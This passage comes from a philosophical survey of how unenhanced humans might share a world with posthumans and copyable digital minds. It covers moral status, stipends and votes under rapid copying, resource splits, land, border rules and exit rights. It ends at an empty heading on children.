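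Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea of higher status but rejects the conclusion that creating post-persons would be wrong. He objects that the comparison with animals conflicts with Agar's own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone, since humans frequently mistreat animals. The proper comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only in justified ways. It is unclear whether animals would be worse off there than in a world without humans, because that depends on how much compensation morality requires, which Agar does not discuss.

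This is a good reply, and it suggests a firmer basis for the domain. If post-persons had to compensate mere persons for making them easier to sacrifice, they could give them land, resources and self-rule. Baseline humans would then hold the domain by right, even though they ranked lower. The designers would have to make the domain worth at least as much as the immunity these humans had lost, and nobody knows how to measure the value of that immunity.

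Douglas also argues that the harm might be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world containing only other sentient animals. The persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of them would lead rich and fulfilling lives, and Douglas thinks it is not clear that creating them would be wrong. Post-persons might lead even better lives, and sacrificing people who became post-persons would be harder to justify. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons.

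The strength of this reply depends on whether we have reason to create good lives. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the view that morality concerns only people who already exist or will exist anyway. A strict version would support Agar, since we would have no reason to create superior beings, and we would have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. But it would also imply that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, so most people reject it. A milder version gives existing people extra weight but not a veto. Designers who accepted it could allow posthumans to exist and reserve something for existing people.

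Douglas later concluded in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (2015) that the possible harms give critics of enhancement a better case than their usual objections do, though not an obviously decisive one.

### Stronger claims without higher status

The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that moral status comes in degrees. On his view, as Shulman and Bostrom describe it, the degree depends on a being's psychological attributes and potentials, and it determines how much each of that being's interests counts:

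moral weight of an interest = strength of the interest × status of the being that has it.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-patient* for a being with higher moral status than a human, and *super-beneficiary* for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. Suppose a dose of medicine would relieve 10 units of pain in either a baseline human with a status of 1 or a super-patient with a status of 3. Multiplying relief by status gives the human's claim a weight of 10 and the super-patient's a weight of 30. A super-beneficiary with a status of 1 might get 30 units of relief from the same dose, so her claim would also have a weight of 30. If everyone then agreed that all persons have equal status, the super-patient's claim would fall to 10, but the super-beneficiary's would stay at 30.

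Buchanan's threshold therefore protects baseline humans from super-patients but not from super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on super-beneficiaries because that case requires only the less controversial assumption that digital minds could have at least the same status as humans. As they report it, Agar's argument in his earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010), already covered beings with greater power or potential for well-being as well as those with greater status.

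They describe several ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Computer hardware may become much cheaper to run than a human body is to feed and house. A mind on fast hardware could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, though its owner would have to pay for the extra hardware. Engineers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures, or make pleasure as intense as the worst pain. They suggest that natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments in a fire, while no single meal offers a comparable gain.

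Digital minds could also be super-beneficiaries in ways that do not depend on pleasure. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, a digital mind could want things that are very easy to provide. If it consists in knowledge, friendship or achievement, a digital mind might attain more of each than a human could. Extremely strong preferences are a more doubtful route. In the standard theory of utility, multiplying all of someone's utilities by a thousand changes none of her choices, so her choices alone cannot show that she wants things more than other people do. Even without appealing to stronger preferences, the possibility of super-beneficiaries does not depend on any single theory of well-being.

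In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so the energy used by a million residents of the protected domain could keep 120 million digital minds alive. If everyone has equal status, each of those minds has as strong an interest in staying alive as each resident. A simple utilitarian would therefore have to give the digital minds everything and let humanity die out once it had stopped being useful. Nozick invented his "utility monster", which gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose, to embarrass utilitarians with that kind of conclusion.

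People who believe in rights are better placed to resist. Many of them hold that residents have no duty to give away everything they own and that nobody else may take it from them. But this protects only what the residents already own. They would still have to compete for public aid and unclaimed resources, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles of equal treatment would then favour digital minds. (How to divide resources and votes when one side can copy itself is a separate problem.)

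Unenhanced humans might claim a special privilege. Some theories that treat justice as a bargain would allow them a large share while they had great power over digital minds, but that argument fails when the power shifts, as Hume's remarks on justice between unequals suggest. Humans might also argue that communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds who worked beside us as advisers or assistants would belong to our communities more than human strangers abroad do. Posthumans could also use the same principle to favour one another over unenhanced humans. A privilege for humans might also resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Shulman and Bostrom consider a rule that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on chips. Under that rule, a settlement could not give an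 exact digital copy of a human a lower status merely because she was made of silicon.

They nevertheless think that designers could defend preserving human property and some social privileges as a practical compromise, because people are uncertain about morality and have reason to avoid conflict. They compare this to the protection that societies give to minorities with expensive needs, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison shows that posthumans would be permitted to protect the domain, but it doesn't settle how much they would owe its residents. Societies plainly owe disabled people more than they owe a royal family, and the comparison leaves open which of the two the residents resemble.

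On Kagan's graded view, the residents' interests would always carry some weight, but posthuman interests could outweigh them if they were great enough. An enforcer told to weigh all interests in each dispute might therefore hand over the residents' domain piece by piece. To prevent this, the settlement would need to give residents fixed entitlements that the enforcer could not reopen whenever someone else would benefit more. Even if everyone had equal status, the same rule would be needed if some posthumans were super-beneficiaries, who gain much more well-being than humans do from the same resources.

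### Who counts as competent

Residents could keep equal status and all their resources and still lose control of their lives. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that a cognitively enhanced majority would be justified in restricting the liberties of an unenhanced minority for the minority's own good. Societies already do this to adults they judge incompetent, for example by appointing guardians to manage their money. Guardians claim to make better decisions for the people in their care without claiming a higher moral status.

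The argument is powerful because competence depends partly on how difficult life is. Most adults today can sign a lease or open a bank account because people of ordinary ability designed those tasks for one another. An enhanced majority might design contracts and machines that suited themselves but led ordinary adults into ruinous mistakes. Wikler denies that current practice recognises a natural right to self-determination that rules out every arrangement that disadvantages less talented people. If he is right, unenhanced residents could not simply insist that the majority keep the world easy enough for them.

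*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) presents the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". Classical liberals allow competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but the paper denies that an enhanced majority could restrict ordinary adults' liberties on these grounds. One could defend that conclusion by treating competence as a fixed standard. An adult who can understand her choices and run an ordinary life would then meet it, even if her neighbours would choose better.

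A fixed standard of competence works best inside the protected domain, where residents can keep their institutions simple. It works less well when they deal with posthumans, because they might be unable to understand a contract drafted by a much more capable mind. If they asked a court to cancel a disastrous land sale for that reason, they would be admitting the weakness that Wikler thinks could justify guardianship. The settlement could avoid this by guaranteeing adult liberties to anyone who met today's ordinary standard of competence, and by requiring posthumans to prove that a resident had understood a bargain before they enforced it against her.

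## Dividing resources and votes when one side can copy itself

A guarantee of adult liberties is easy to extend to newcomers, because giving another million people the right not to be enslaved does not reduce anyone else's right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds a case for giving digital minds mostly rights of this kind, such as rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital minds more legitimate power.

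A yearly payment from a common fund and a vote in a common election are both shares of a fixed total, so every new claimant leaves less for the rest. Human populations grow slowly enough for institutions to adjust, but a digital mind could copy itself as fast as it could find hardware to run on. A society that had promised everyone an equal share might have to break that promise within a year.

### Equal stipends

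Shulman and Bostrom use universal basic income as their example because it is a common proposal for supporting people who lose their jobs to automation. Suppose a fund pays out $100 trillion a year to 10 billion humans, or $10,000 each. One billion digital minds then join on equal terms and double their number every month.

| Months after joining | Digital minds | Equal stipend, per year | Human share of the population |
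|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | $9,091 | 91% |
| 3 | 8 billion | $5,556 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 billion | $3,846 | 38% |
| 6 | 64 billion | $1,351 | 14% |
| 12 | 4,096 billion | $24 | 0.24% |

Slower copying would only postpone the result. As long as the stipend exceeds the cost of running a digital mind, each payment can finance another copy, so the population keeps growing until the stipend falls to that cost. If a copy costs $24 a year to run, the fund ends up paying about four trillion recipients $24 a year each, which is enough to run a digital mind but too little to feed a human.

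The copies would also work, and their taxes might enlarge the fund. But to restore the $10,000 stipend after a year, the fund would have to grow about 410-fold, so the average copy would have to pay in nearly as much as it drew out. Shulman and Bostrom think wages might fall instead. If producers keep making digital minds until the last one earns only what it costs to run, there will be nothing left in wages to tax. A government could still tax whoever owns the hardware and the land, much as Moravec wanted to tax the robot companies, but it would have to divide that revenue among trillions of recipients.

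The stipends may not need to be equal. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that many countries pay disability benefits and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, a state could pay humans more without treating anyone as inferior.

That seems right as a point about fairness, but paying by need instead of equally protects humans only for a short time. Suppose each digital mind needs only $10 a year and the humans receive the rest. After twelve months the digital minds need $41 trillion, which leaves each human a tolerable $5,900. A month later they need $82 trillion, and each human gets $1,800. A month after that, the digital minds' subsistence alone costs more than the whole fund.

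Shulman and Bostrom also consider departing from equal payments by spending the money where it does the most good. This is worse for humans, because the same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind but only a day for a human.

Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom list rapid reproduction among the ways for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. A trillion copies may enjoy more total well-being than 10 billion humans, but it doesn't follow that any of them, or all of them together, use resources with the superhuman efficiency that the term requires. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put the passage in the wrong place.

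The two problems need different treatment. A limit on copying would protect the stipend, which would otherwise collapse even if every digital mind were only as good as a human at turning money into well-being. But it would not address the case of a single, enormously efficient mind with an overwhelming claim to the fund.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer an argument against that second claim in *Artificial Persons*. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted the state to distribute *primary goods* (rights, opportunities and income) without considering how much pleasure each citizen gets from them. Under such a rule, a super-beneficiary gets the same income as everyone else. But shares still depend on the number of persons, so the rule doesn't stop someone from getting more by becoming a thousand persons.

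### Equal votes

Votes are the more dangerous problem, because whoever holds a majority can rewrite the stipend, the tax code and the law of property. If everyone has one vote, the digital minds in the example become the majority in the fourth month. After a year the humans cast about one vote in 410.

The digital minds need not want this outcome themselves. A human politician or company could order the voters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who may create such minds. (They call these propositions tentative and do not firmly endorse them.)

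The problem becomes stranger if copies can merge again. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster" that is one individual on Monday, divides into a thousand duplicates on Tuesday, and recombines on Wednesday into one individual with all the duplicates' memories. On Thursday it divides again, but two hundred of the duplicates leave to lead separate lives and never return.

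If each duplicate gets a full vote, the monster can divide before an election to gain votes and merge afterwards. A copy costs $24 a year to run, so running a million extra voters for one day would cost about $66,000. If all the duplicates share one vote and one stipend, the two hundred who wanted lives of their own will have little money and almost no political say unless they merge back. Schwitzgebel thinks that being forced to merge might resemble a death sentence.

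A cautious state might refuse to count digital minds fully until it knew whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel considers giving each one a fraction of a vote equal to the probability that it is a person, with 15% as his example. In the case above, humans would then become a voting minority in the seventh month instead of the fourth, and would hold under 2% of the votes after a year. His own reason for rejecting the compromise is that it makes digital minds second-class citizens if they are persons, and that even 15% of a vote each could do great damage if they are not.

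Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that consciousness should decide who gets a vote. On Rawls's account, a person is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that an unconscious machine could have both. In their view, today's systems have neither, and future systems would probably acquire them only if engineers deliberately built them in. Schwitzgebel assumes that consciousness does matter, so a state that followed him might exclude unconscious machines that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would enfranchise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would not extend human terms unchanged, though, because they argue that beings able to split and merge at will would have valid claims that differ from ours.

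### Bonds, shared votes and human privilege

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging any remedy by how we would view it if it were applied to humans. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely limit its use, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. A limit that would be acceptable for humans with that power may also be acceptable for digital minds that have it.

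They add two principles, which Bostrom had earlier set out with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under *substrate non-discrimination*, two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are built from neurons or chips. *Ontogeny non-discrimination* extends the rule to how the beings came to exist, for example by birth or by copying.

These principles forbid less than their names suggest. Mathers notes that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the substrate principle and still deny digital minds all rights, since on that view no machine has the same experience as a human. Bostrom and Shulman say that equal status does not always require equal treatment. They would allow a state to limit the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive to make more. The comparison with humans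 who had the same powers is therefore the harder test to pass.

*Bonds.* Shulman and Bostrom propose that anyone who creates a mind might first have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. Without any discrimination by material or origin, the rule could apply to everyone. The bond that pays a given income forever is

bond = yearly income ÷ interest rate,

so at 2% interest a mind that needs $24 a year requires a bond of $1,200. This protects the fund, because the new mind never has to draw on it. It barely protects elections, because $1,200 is a modest price for a permanent voter. A bond that paid the full $10,000 stipend would cost $500,000 and would slow copying a great deal, but most human parents could not afford it either. The rule would have to exempt ordinary births, and then it needs some principle for deciding which births are ordinary.

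*Quotas.* An equal allowance of two descendants per person would not prevent rapid copying. If a digital mind can use its allowance in a month, and each copy gets its own allowance, the newest generation doubles every month. The quota has to limit the growth of a whole lineage or community over calendar time, for instance by forbidding any community to grow by more than 1% a year. Most human communities would hardly notice this limit, although some religious ones grow faster. The cap satisfies both principles because it does not refer to chips or copying, and it is the only remedy here that protects both the fund and the ballot. However, it severely restricts reproductive liberty, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, and enforcing it would require inspecting every computer able to run a mind.

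Enforcement will sometimes fail, and illegal copies will exist through no fault of their own. The state could refuse them a stipend and let them die, or support them and thereby reward whoever made them. The least bad answer is probably to support the copies and make their creator pay.

*Shared votes.* Anyone who creates a duplicate might have to split their voting power with it. In the example, the four trillion digital minds would together keep their original one billion votes, and the humans would permanently keep 91% of the total. This rule is consistent with the substrate principle, since a human who learned to duplicate herself would face it too. It is harder to reconcile with the ontogeny principle, because a mind that engineers built from scratch might have a full vote while its exact twin, made by copying, had one four-thousandth of a vote.

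Human parents do not split their votes with their children, so a rule that makes copies share one vote needs to explain the difference. The best explanation is that children grow up to disagree with their parents, whereas a new copy has the same opinions as its original and would vote the same way. But this justifies sharing only while the copies remain alike. The state could treat copies as it treats immigrants and give each a full vote after a waiting period of, say, eighteen years of separate life. That is fair to the copies, but unless their growth in number is capped from the start, it only delays the arrival of trillions of voters by eighteen years. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would also experience the wait as eighteen thousand years.

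A rule that makes copies share one vote would also have to cover minds that are not copies, or a creator could evade it by making a million slightly different supporters. But if every manufactured mind has to share its creator's vote, a mind made by a company would have no vote at all, because companies do not vote.

*Human privilege.* The simplest remedy is to reserve the stipend, or the vote, for humans. This violates the substrate principle, since it would exclude even an exact digital copy of a human. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the injustice with Emma, an AI whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. She is subject to the law but cannot vote, own property or make contracts, and the company that made her forbids her even to form political views, in case they annoy its customers. The danger of copying is a reason to restrict how Emma may use her ability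 to copy herself, but not a reason to exclude her if she has never done so and has no plans to.

Politics may nevertheless start by privileging humans. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast was that half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm and only 30% would support civil rights beyond that. A human electorate with those opinions would not give digital minds equal votes. That refusal would protect humans while they ran the state, but digital minds would have good reason to resent it once humans lost control.

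A settlement could give humans security without giving their votes extra weight. Many federations give small members vetoes or more seats than their population warrants, based on territory rather than on what their people are made of. The protected domain could likewise have a veto over changes to its own boundaries and laws, while digital minds, with a cap on their growth, would have equal votes on everything else. Emma could then vote, and the domain's residents could not lose their homes in an election.

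### A small share of a very large total

The same approach might work for resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

If humans kept 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries got the rest, each side would give up little to avoid the outcome it fears most. For a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests that from an ordinary human standpoint, the split may be over 90% as good as owning everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that 0.01% of it would far exceed all present wealth.

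Suppose that without a deal each side has an even chance of taking everything. On a scale where everything is worth 1, that gamble is worth 0.5 to each side, while the split is worth about 0.9 to the humans and 0.9999 to the super-beneficiaries. Humans should prefer the gamble only if their chance of winning is above 90%, and super-beneficiaries only if theirs is above 99.99%. This comparison assumes that nobody yet knows who will win. Super-beneficiaries who later became certain of winning would have less reason to accept the split, and whether they still would is a separate test of the settlement.

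Moral uncertainty is another reason for the split, and Shulman and Bostrom also cite it in defence of human property. They would add measures against the efficient production of misery, which nearly everyone wants to prevent.

The logic does not depend on super-beneficiaries. *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* notes that it would work equally well with a machine that wanted only to make paperclips, since 99.99% of the universe would make almost as many paperclips as all of it. The essay adds that, unfortunately, nobody knows how to make such a deal and know that it will hold. Shulman and Bostrom agree that describing the split is easier than making it hold, and one of their suggestions is to ensure that most of the digital minds we create want to uphold it.

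The split would give humans ample energy, since 0.01% of the Sun's output is roughly two billion times what humanity uses today. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans could leave all of Earth's sunlight to humans, and this would use up only a tiny fraction of the human share.

Sparing Earth looks less trivial when one counts lives. Shulman and Bostrom use an illustrative rate of 120 digital minds for the energy of one human. At that rate, if one human's energy is what an average person uses now, the sunlight falling on Earth could support about ten quadrillion digital minds. A total utilitarian who accepts the split tolerates that loss to avoid the risk of losing far more. Once there was no longer any risk, a total utilitarian would see ten quadrillion lives forgone for the sake of a few billion.

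Matter is also scarcer than light. Earth contains about half the mass of the solar system's rocky planets, so anyone who wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would give up a good deal by leaving it intact. While nearly all industry is still on Earth, sparing the planet would mean giving up almost everything anyone has. Protecting it becomes a small sacrifice only once posthumans have expanded into space.

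Dividing resources by place and time would let each side give up what it values least. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarians do not care where or when well-being occurs, so their share could lie mostly in faraway galaxies and the distant future. Humans, who care a great deal about living here and now, could keep the resources closest in space and time.

### Whether one ten-thousandth is enough

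Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain the 90% figure. Presumably they think extra resources matter less and less to people who already live extremely well. But Mathers notes that Bostrom had doubts about this in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, because a technologically advanced society might find new ways to make humans happy that require a lot of resources.

How fast the benefits decline makes a large difference. Suppose every tenfold increase in resources above today's level adds the same amount to human well-being. The Sun's whole output is about 20 trillion times present energy use, which is 13.3 tenfold steps. The human 0.01% is four steps lower, at 9.3, so it provides

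9.3 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 70%

of the benefit of owning the whole Sun. To reach 90%, the total would have to be 40 tenfold steps above today's level, because only then would losing four of them cost a tenth of the benefit. If people instead have all they could want at a million times present resources, the split is as good as owning everything. The claim of 90% is plausible, then, for people whose wants run out, and doubtful for people who would always find some use for ten times more.

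Others have goals that a comfortable life would not satisfy, such as keeping distant galaxies wild or having intelligent life everywhere worship God. If a person values each galaxy equally, 0.01% of the galaxies gives her 0.01% of what she wants. Someone who thinks humanity ought to govern its own future loses even more, because holding 0.01% gives no influence over the other 99.99%. These people are not being greedy, and a bigger pension would not address their objection. A veto over the domain's own affairs would give them control of their home, and some would accept that. But anyone who insists on deciding the fate of the cosmos wants the same control as the super-beneficiaries, and at most one side can have it.

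Bostrom and Shulman partly accommodate these people by proposing three minimum shares, each of which they consider harder to defend than the last. First, everybody should have at least a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming posthuman. Second, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to it. Third, incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, for example 10%, and this should be broadly distributed.

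A quadrillionth share would make a person very rich, since a quadrillionth of the Sun's output alone is about 160 million times the energy an average person uses today. Shares for 8.2 billion people would add up to about 0.0008% of the total, a twelfth of what the split would give them. The 10% share is a thousand times larger than the split. A total utilitarian would have to give up a tenth of everything for it, which helps explain why Bostrom and Shulman regard it as the weakest claim. It is also the only one of the three that would give humans much say over what happens beyond their own domain.

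Each minimum needs a rule for who receives it. A single digital mind that doubled every month would have a quadrillion copies after about fifty months, and if each could claim a quadrillionth, nothing would remain for anyone else. The entitlement therefore has to belong to people alive on a fixed date, and their copies and descendants have to share it. Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that past generations should also receive some consideration, perhaps over 1% of humanity's allocation, which others could spend on carrying out the wishes of the dead.

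"Incumbent humanity" is also a different group from baseline humans, because many people alive at the start might later transform themselves and take their portions with them. If nine in ten did so, a 10% share for humanity would leave baseline humans with 1%. A designer who wanted the protected domain to last would have to assign part of the allocation to the domain itself, so that people who left could not take it.

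### Land on Earth

Energy and manufactured goods can become vastly more abundant, but the supply of land on Earth, including sought-after places like the Mediterranean coast, is nearly fixed. There are about 1.8 hectares per person alive today, counting deserts and Antarctica. If the human population doubled, that would fall to 0.9 hectares, however rich everyone was. Many people would be happy to live in taller buildings, at sea or in virtual places, but these options would not satisfy a family that wanted its own valley or two religions that wanted the same hill.

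The 99.99/0.01 split could make land harder for humans to keep. If super-beneficiaries spent one ten-thousandth of their wealth on land, they could match a bid that used everything humanity owned. They might have little use for farmland, but a few who wanted to own historic cities would be enough to drive up prices. Because the richest bidders would set the price of land, a share of wealth would not guarantee humans territory. The settlement would have to grant the protected domain specific land and water that outsiders may not buy.

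## Drawing the borders: technology, exit, children and persuasion

Even if outsiders could not buy land in the domain, they could change it by selling machines to its residents, polluting its rivers, hiring away its doctors or persuading its children to leave. The border rules have to deal with all of these, and each rule can let through too much or too little.

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reproduced on Slate Star Codex Abridged, describes a wizard who reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any like-minded group that wants to found a colony. Each colony writes a charter and governs itself as it likes. A central government, UniGov, stops the colonies from invading or polluting one another, blocks unwanted broadcasts and guarantees that anyone may leave. Alexander notes that Nozick proposed something similar, but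 Alexander's sketch has more detail about borders. His colonists are all ordinary humans, so some of the rules need changing if one colony is vastly more capable than its neighbours.

### Which technologies to bar, and who decides

Alexander's experience of dieting suggests that letting each resident refuse whatever she does not want is not enough. His coworkers kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge, and although nobody made him eat one, he knew he always would. Implants would create much stronger pressure, because a teacher who refused one might lose her job to a colleague who had accepted. A personal right to refuse does little for her, whereas a ban throughout the domain lets her stay as she is without that risk.

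The domain could bar anything that raises a person's abilities above the present human range, along with any machine that reasons at or above the human level, and let its towns and villages decide about all other technology. A list of forbidden devices, by contrast, would soon go out of date. Medicine is the hard case, since a drug that prevents dementia might also improve memory in healthy people.

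Baccarini and Perhat's *Living According to Conscience* (2021) recalls a dispute that followed the end of smallpox in India. The goddess Sittala Devi, worshipped as a protector against the disease, had lost her purpose. Some critics regretted this cultural loss and treated the preference for health over sickness as a Western habit of thought. Baccarini and Perhat side with the political theorist Brian Barry, who sees nothing particularly Western about that preference. If he is right, adults may refuse a treatment for themselves, but a community needs a far better reason to withhold it from a sick child.

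The residents should decide which technologies to admit, because an enforcer that admitted them for the residents' own good would be treating the residents as incompetent. They also need to be able to change their minds. A device is hard to expel once people's livelihoods depend on it, so each permit could lapse after ten years unless the residents vote to renew it. The system is failing if residents who dislike a device renew its permit because their farms and clinics can no longer run without it.

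### Entry, trade and land

Alexander lets every colony restrict immigration except the capital, which takes anyone. A baseline domain would need at least as much control over immigration as those colonies have, since enough enhanced settlers could outvote the people it exists to protect. Posthumans might still visit for a limited time, without voting rights, to see relatives or to help after an earthquake. If officials kept extending these visits, they would in effect be letting the visitors settle.

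Trade is dangerous when it destroys the domain's ability to do without it. Suppose cheap imports have put most farmers out of business, the domain has three months of food in store, and restoring the abandoned fields would take two years. A supplier could demand almost anything by threatening to stop deliveries, without using force. Residents should therefore track how long they could last without each essential import and how long they would need to replace it, and restrict the import if replacing it would take longer than they could last.

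A ban on land sales leaves gaps too. An outsider could lease a valley, buy it through a resident acting as a front, or lend money to farmers on terms that dictate what they plant. The land register might show nothing wrong, so officials should also watch how much of the land's income goes to outsiders.

Kukathas, the critic of Nozick's framework, would probably object to a law that forbids outsiders to buy land. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) summarises Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) as arguing that minority groups should get no special rights but may run themselves illiberally. On that view, residents may forbid one another to have implants, but the land law looks like a special right. Joint ownership would avoid the objection, but it would protect the domain only while the owners declined to sell.

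### Harm from outside

Alexander distinguishes two versions of the rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Under the strict version, a government may act only against violence and theft. Under the loose version, it may also act against indirect harms, such as tobacco advertising or the erosion of trust. Some real harms go unaddressed under the strict version, but the loose one can reopen old disputes about religion and sex, because anyone can claim that a neighbour's habits damage society. Alexander's colonies may apply the loose version within their own borders, while UniGov mostly applies the strict one between colonies and adds a rule against pollution.

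If baseline humans could object to every indirect harm from posthumans, they might complain that immortal neighbours made their children discontented, and posthumans could hardly live anywhere. If they could object only to violence and theft, they would have no remedy against an industry whose waste heat ruined their harvests. A workable rule might limit physical effects at the border, such as heat, radiation, germs and lost water or sunlight, whether or not anyone intended them. Baseline humans could check those limits with instruments they understood, even if they didn't understand the technology causing the effects.

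Weapons need a different approach, because measuring their effects at the border would be too late. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make means of global destruction widely available, and they want institutions that can regulate dangerous innovations early. They describe a digital mind that would inspect a private computer, report only whether a crime was under way, and then discard its memories of the search. Its code could be public, though baseline humans might not understand it. Inspection is failing if the enforcer keeps discovering dangerous projects through accidents.

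Surveillance is harder to define. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a sufficiently capable AI might infer a person's private thoughts in detail from his public behaviour, and so violate his privacy merely by thinking. A law against hidden cameras would not prevent that. A posthuman who watched a farmer at market might work out the lowest price he would take for his herd. Residents could test for this by sealing their lowest prices in envelopes before they bargained. If outsiders repeatedly offered just above the sealed prices, they would probably be inferring those prices from the residents' behaviour.

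### Whether the freedom to leave is enough

Kukathas relies on exit to protect people from their own communities. Baccarini and Perhat explain that, in his view, nobody should have to live in a way her conscience rejects, so no central authority may impose its values on communities that do not share them. A community may treat its members unequally and teach them nothing about other ways of life, as long as it does not enslave them or hold them by force. His example is Fatima, who has accepted her role as a wife and mother in her village. Nobody would stop her from leaving, and Kukathas considers her free even if she does not know she could go.

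He admits that leaving can be "extremely costly" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*), but he denies that this amounts to coercion. An employer who raises a worker's wages makes it more expensive for her to quit without wronging her.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the members who most need to leave, often women, are the least able to do so. Baccarini and Perhat make a similar point with Meliha, who lives much as Fatima does and hates it. At first she does not know that any other kind of community exists. Even if she found out, she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived, she would lack the skills to live decently among strangers. No one uses force to keep her. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that real freedom to leave requires information, practical abilities and a decent life to go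 to. They reject the comparison with the employer because the community's own practices have made every alternative open to Meliha miserable.

Their reply is convincing, and a large power gap strengthens it. A woman who wants to leave her village may not want to become posthuman, but she might be as helpless as Meliha if she lived unenhanced among posthumans. She needs somewhere else to live as a baseline human. Alexander's capital would work, because it is neutral and admits everyone. UniGov also flies people out of their colonies for free. Without such a place, she might have to choose between obeying her village and becoming posthuman.

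However, equipping every member to leave can damage the community. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath 2010) uses a polygamous American sect, the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, to show what can go wrong. Some of its young men, known as the "lost boys", left by choice, and many of them fell into unemployment and substance abuse. The right to leave had, by itself, done little for them. Later the authorities removed 439 children and young women from the sect's Texas ranch, some of the women against their stated wishes, after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage.

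Ben-Porath would keep exit rights narrow and have the surrounding society provide "entrance paths", like the help documented immigrants get, so that adults who leave can find work and take part in civic life. This suits the settlement well, since posthumans could easily provide it and the domain would not have to change its customs. But it would not help Meliha until somebody told her about it, so the enforcer would also need a right to speak to every adult in private.

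Alexander doubts that many people would leave even then, because property, family, friends and jobs keep them where they are. Comparing how many people want to leave with how many do is more informative than the departure rate alone. If 5% of men and 5% of women say in confidence that they want to leave, and a few years later 4% of the men but only 0.5% of the women have left, something is probably holding the women back.

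Officials would have to ask people rather than judge by appearances. Parekh notes in *Varied Moral World* that several Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely wore the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys how they wished to be treated, while many French feminists saw only subordination in it. Free exit can also fail by emptying the community, and the Amish provide evidence on how many departures a community can survive.

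### Paying to leave, and coming back

Alexander worries about parents who use a colony's excellent schools and then move away to avoid the taxes that pay for them. UniGov might tax them extra after they leave and keep the money rather than give it to the colony, because someone who fled an oppressive colony should not have to support it. The domain would face the same problem with doctors who trained at public expense and left to transform. They could probably repay the cost easily once they were posthuman, but a fee due before departure would trap the poor.

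A community might also ask its members to promise never to leave. The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks a voluntary choice can bind a person for life. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* objects that the law already releases people from some ruinous commitments through bankruptcy and divorce. Allowing release seems the better model, especially for people who promised before they knew what posthuman life would be like. The domain could reasonably require members to give notice and repay debts, but the enforcer should not bring anyone back by force.

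Leaving to become posthuman calls for more caution than moving to a new home. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may alter their own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and then refuse to change back because their new motives make them want to stay as they are. For digital minds, they suggest that an earlier saved version could observe the effects of a change and veto it. Since a biological brain has no saved version, the nearest substitute might be to transform in stages, with a long pause before any change that affects a person's motives.

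If nobody could return, people who left would lose their families, and some would stay for that reason alone. But if return were unlimited, residents might vote to keep ordinary lifespans at home, then spend a month outside undoing forty years of ageing and come back young. A reasonable rule would let anyone who had not transformed return freely. Posthumans could meet their relatives in a border town, and could resettle in the domain only after giving up their added abilities, if that were possible. Heavy travel for treatments banned at home would show that many residents no longer believed in the ban.

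### What to tell the children

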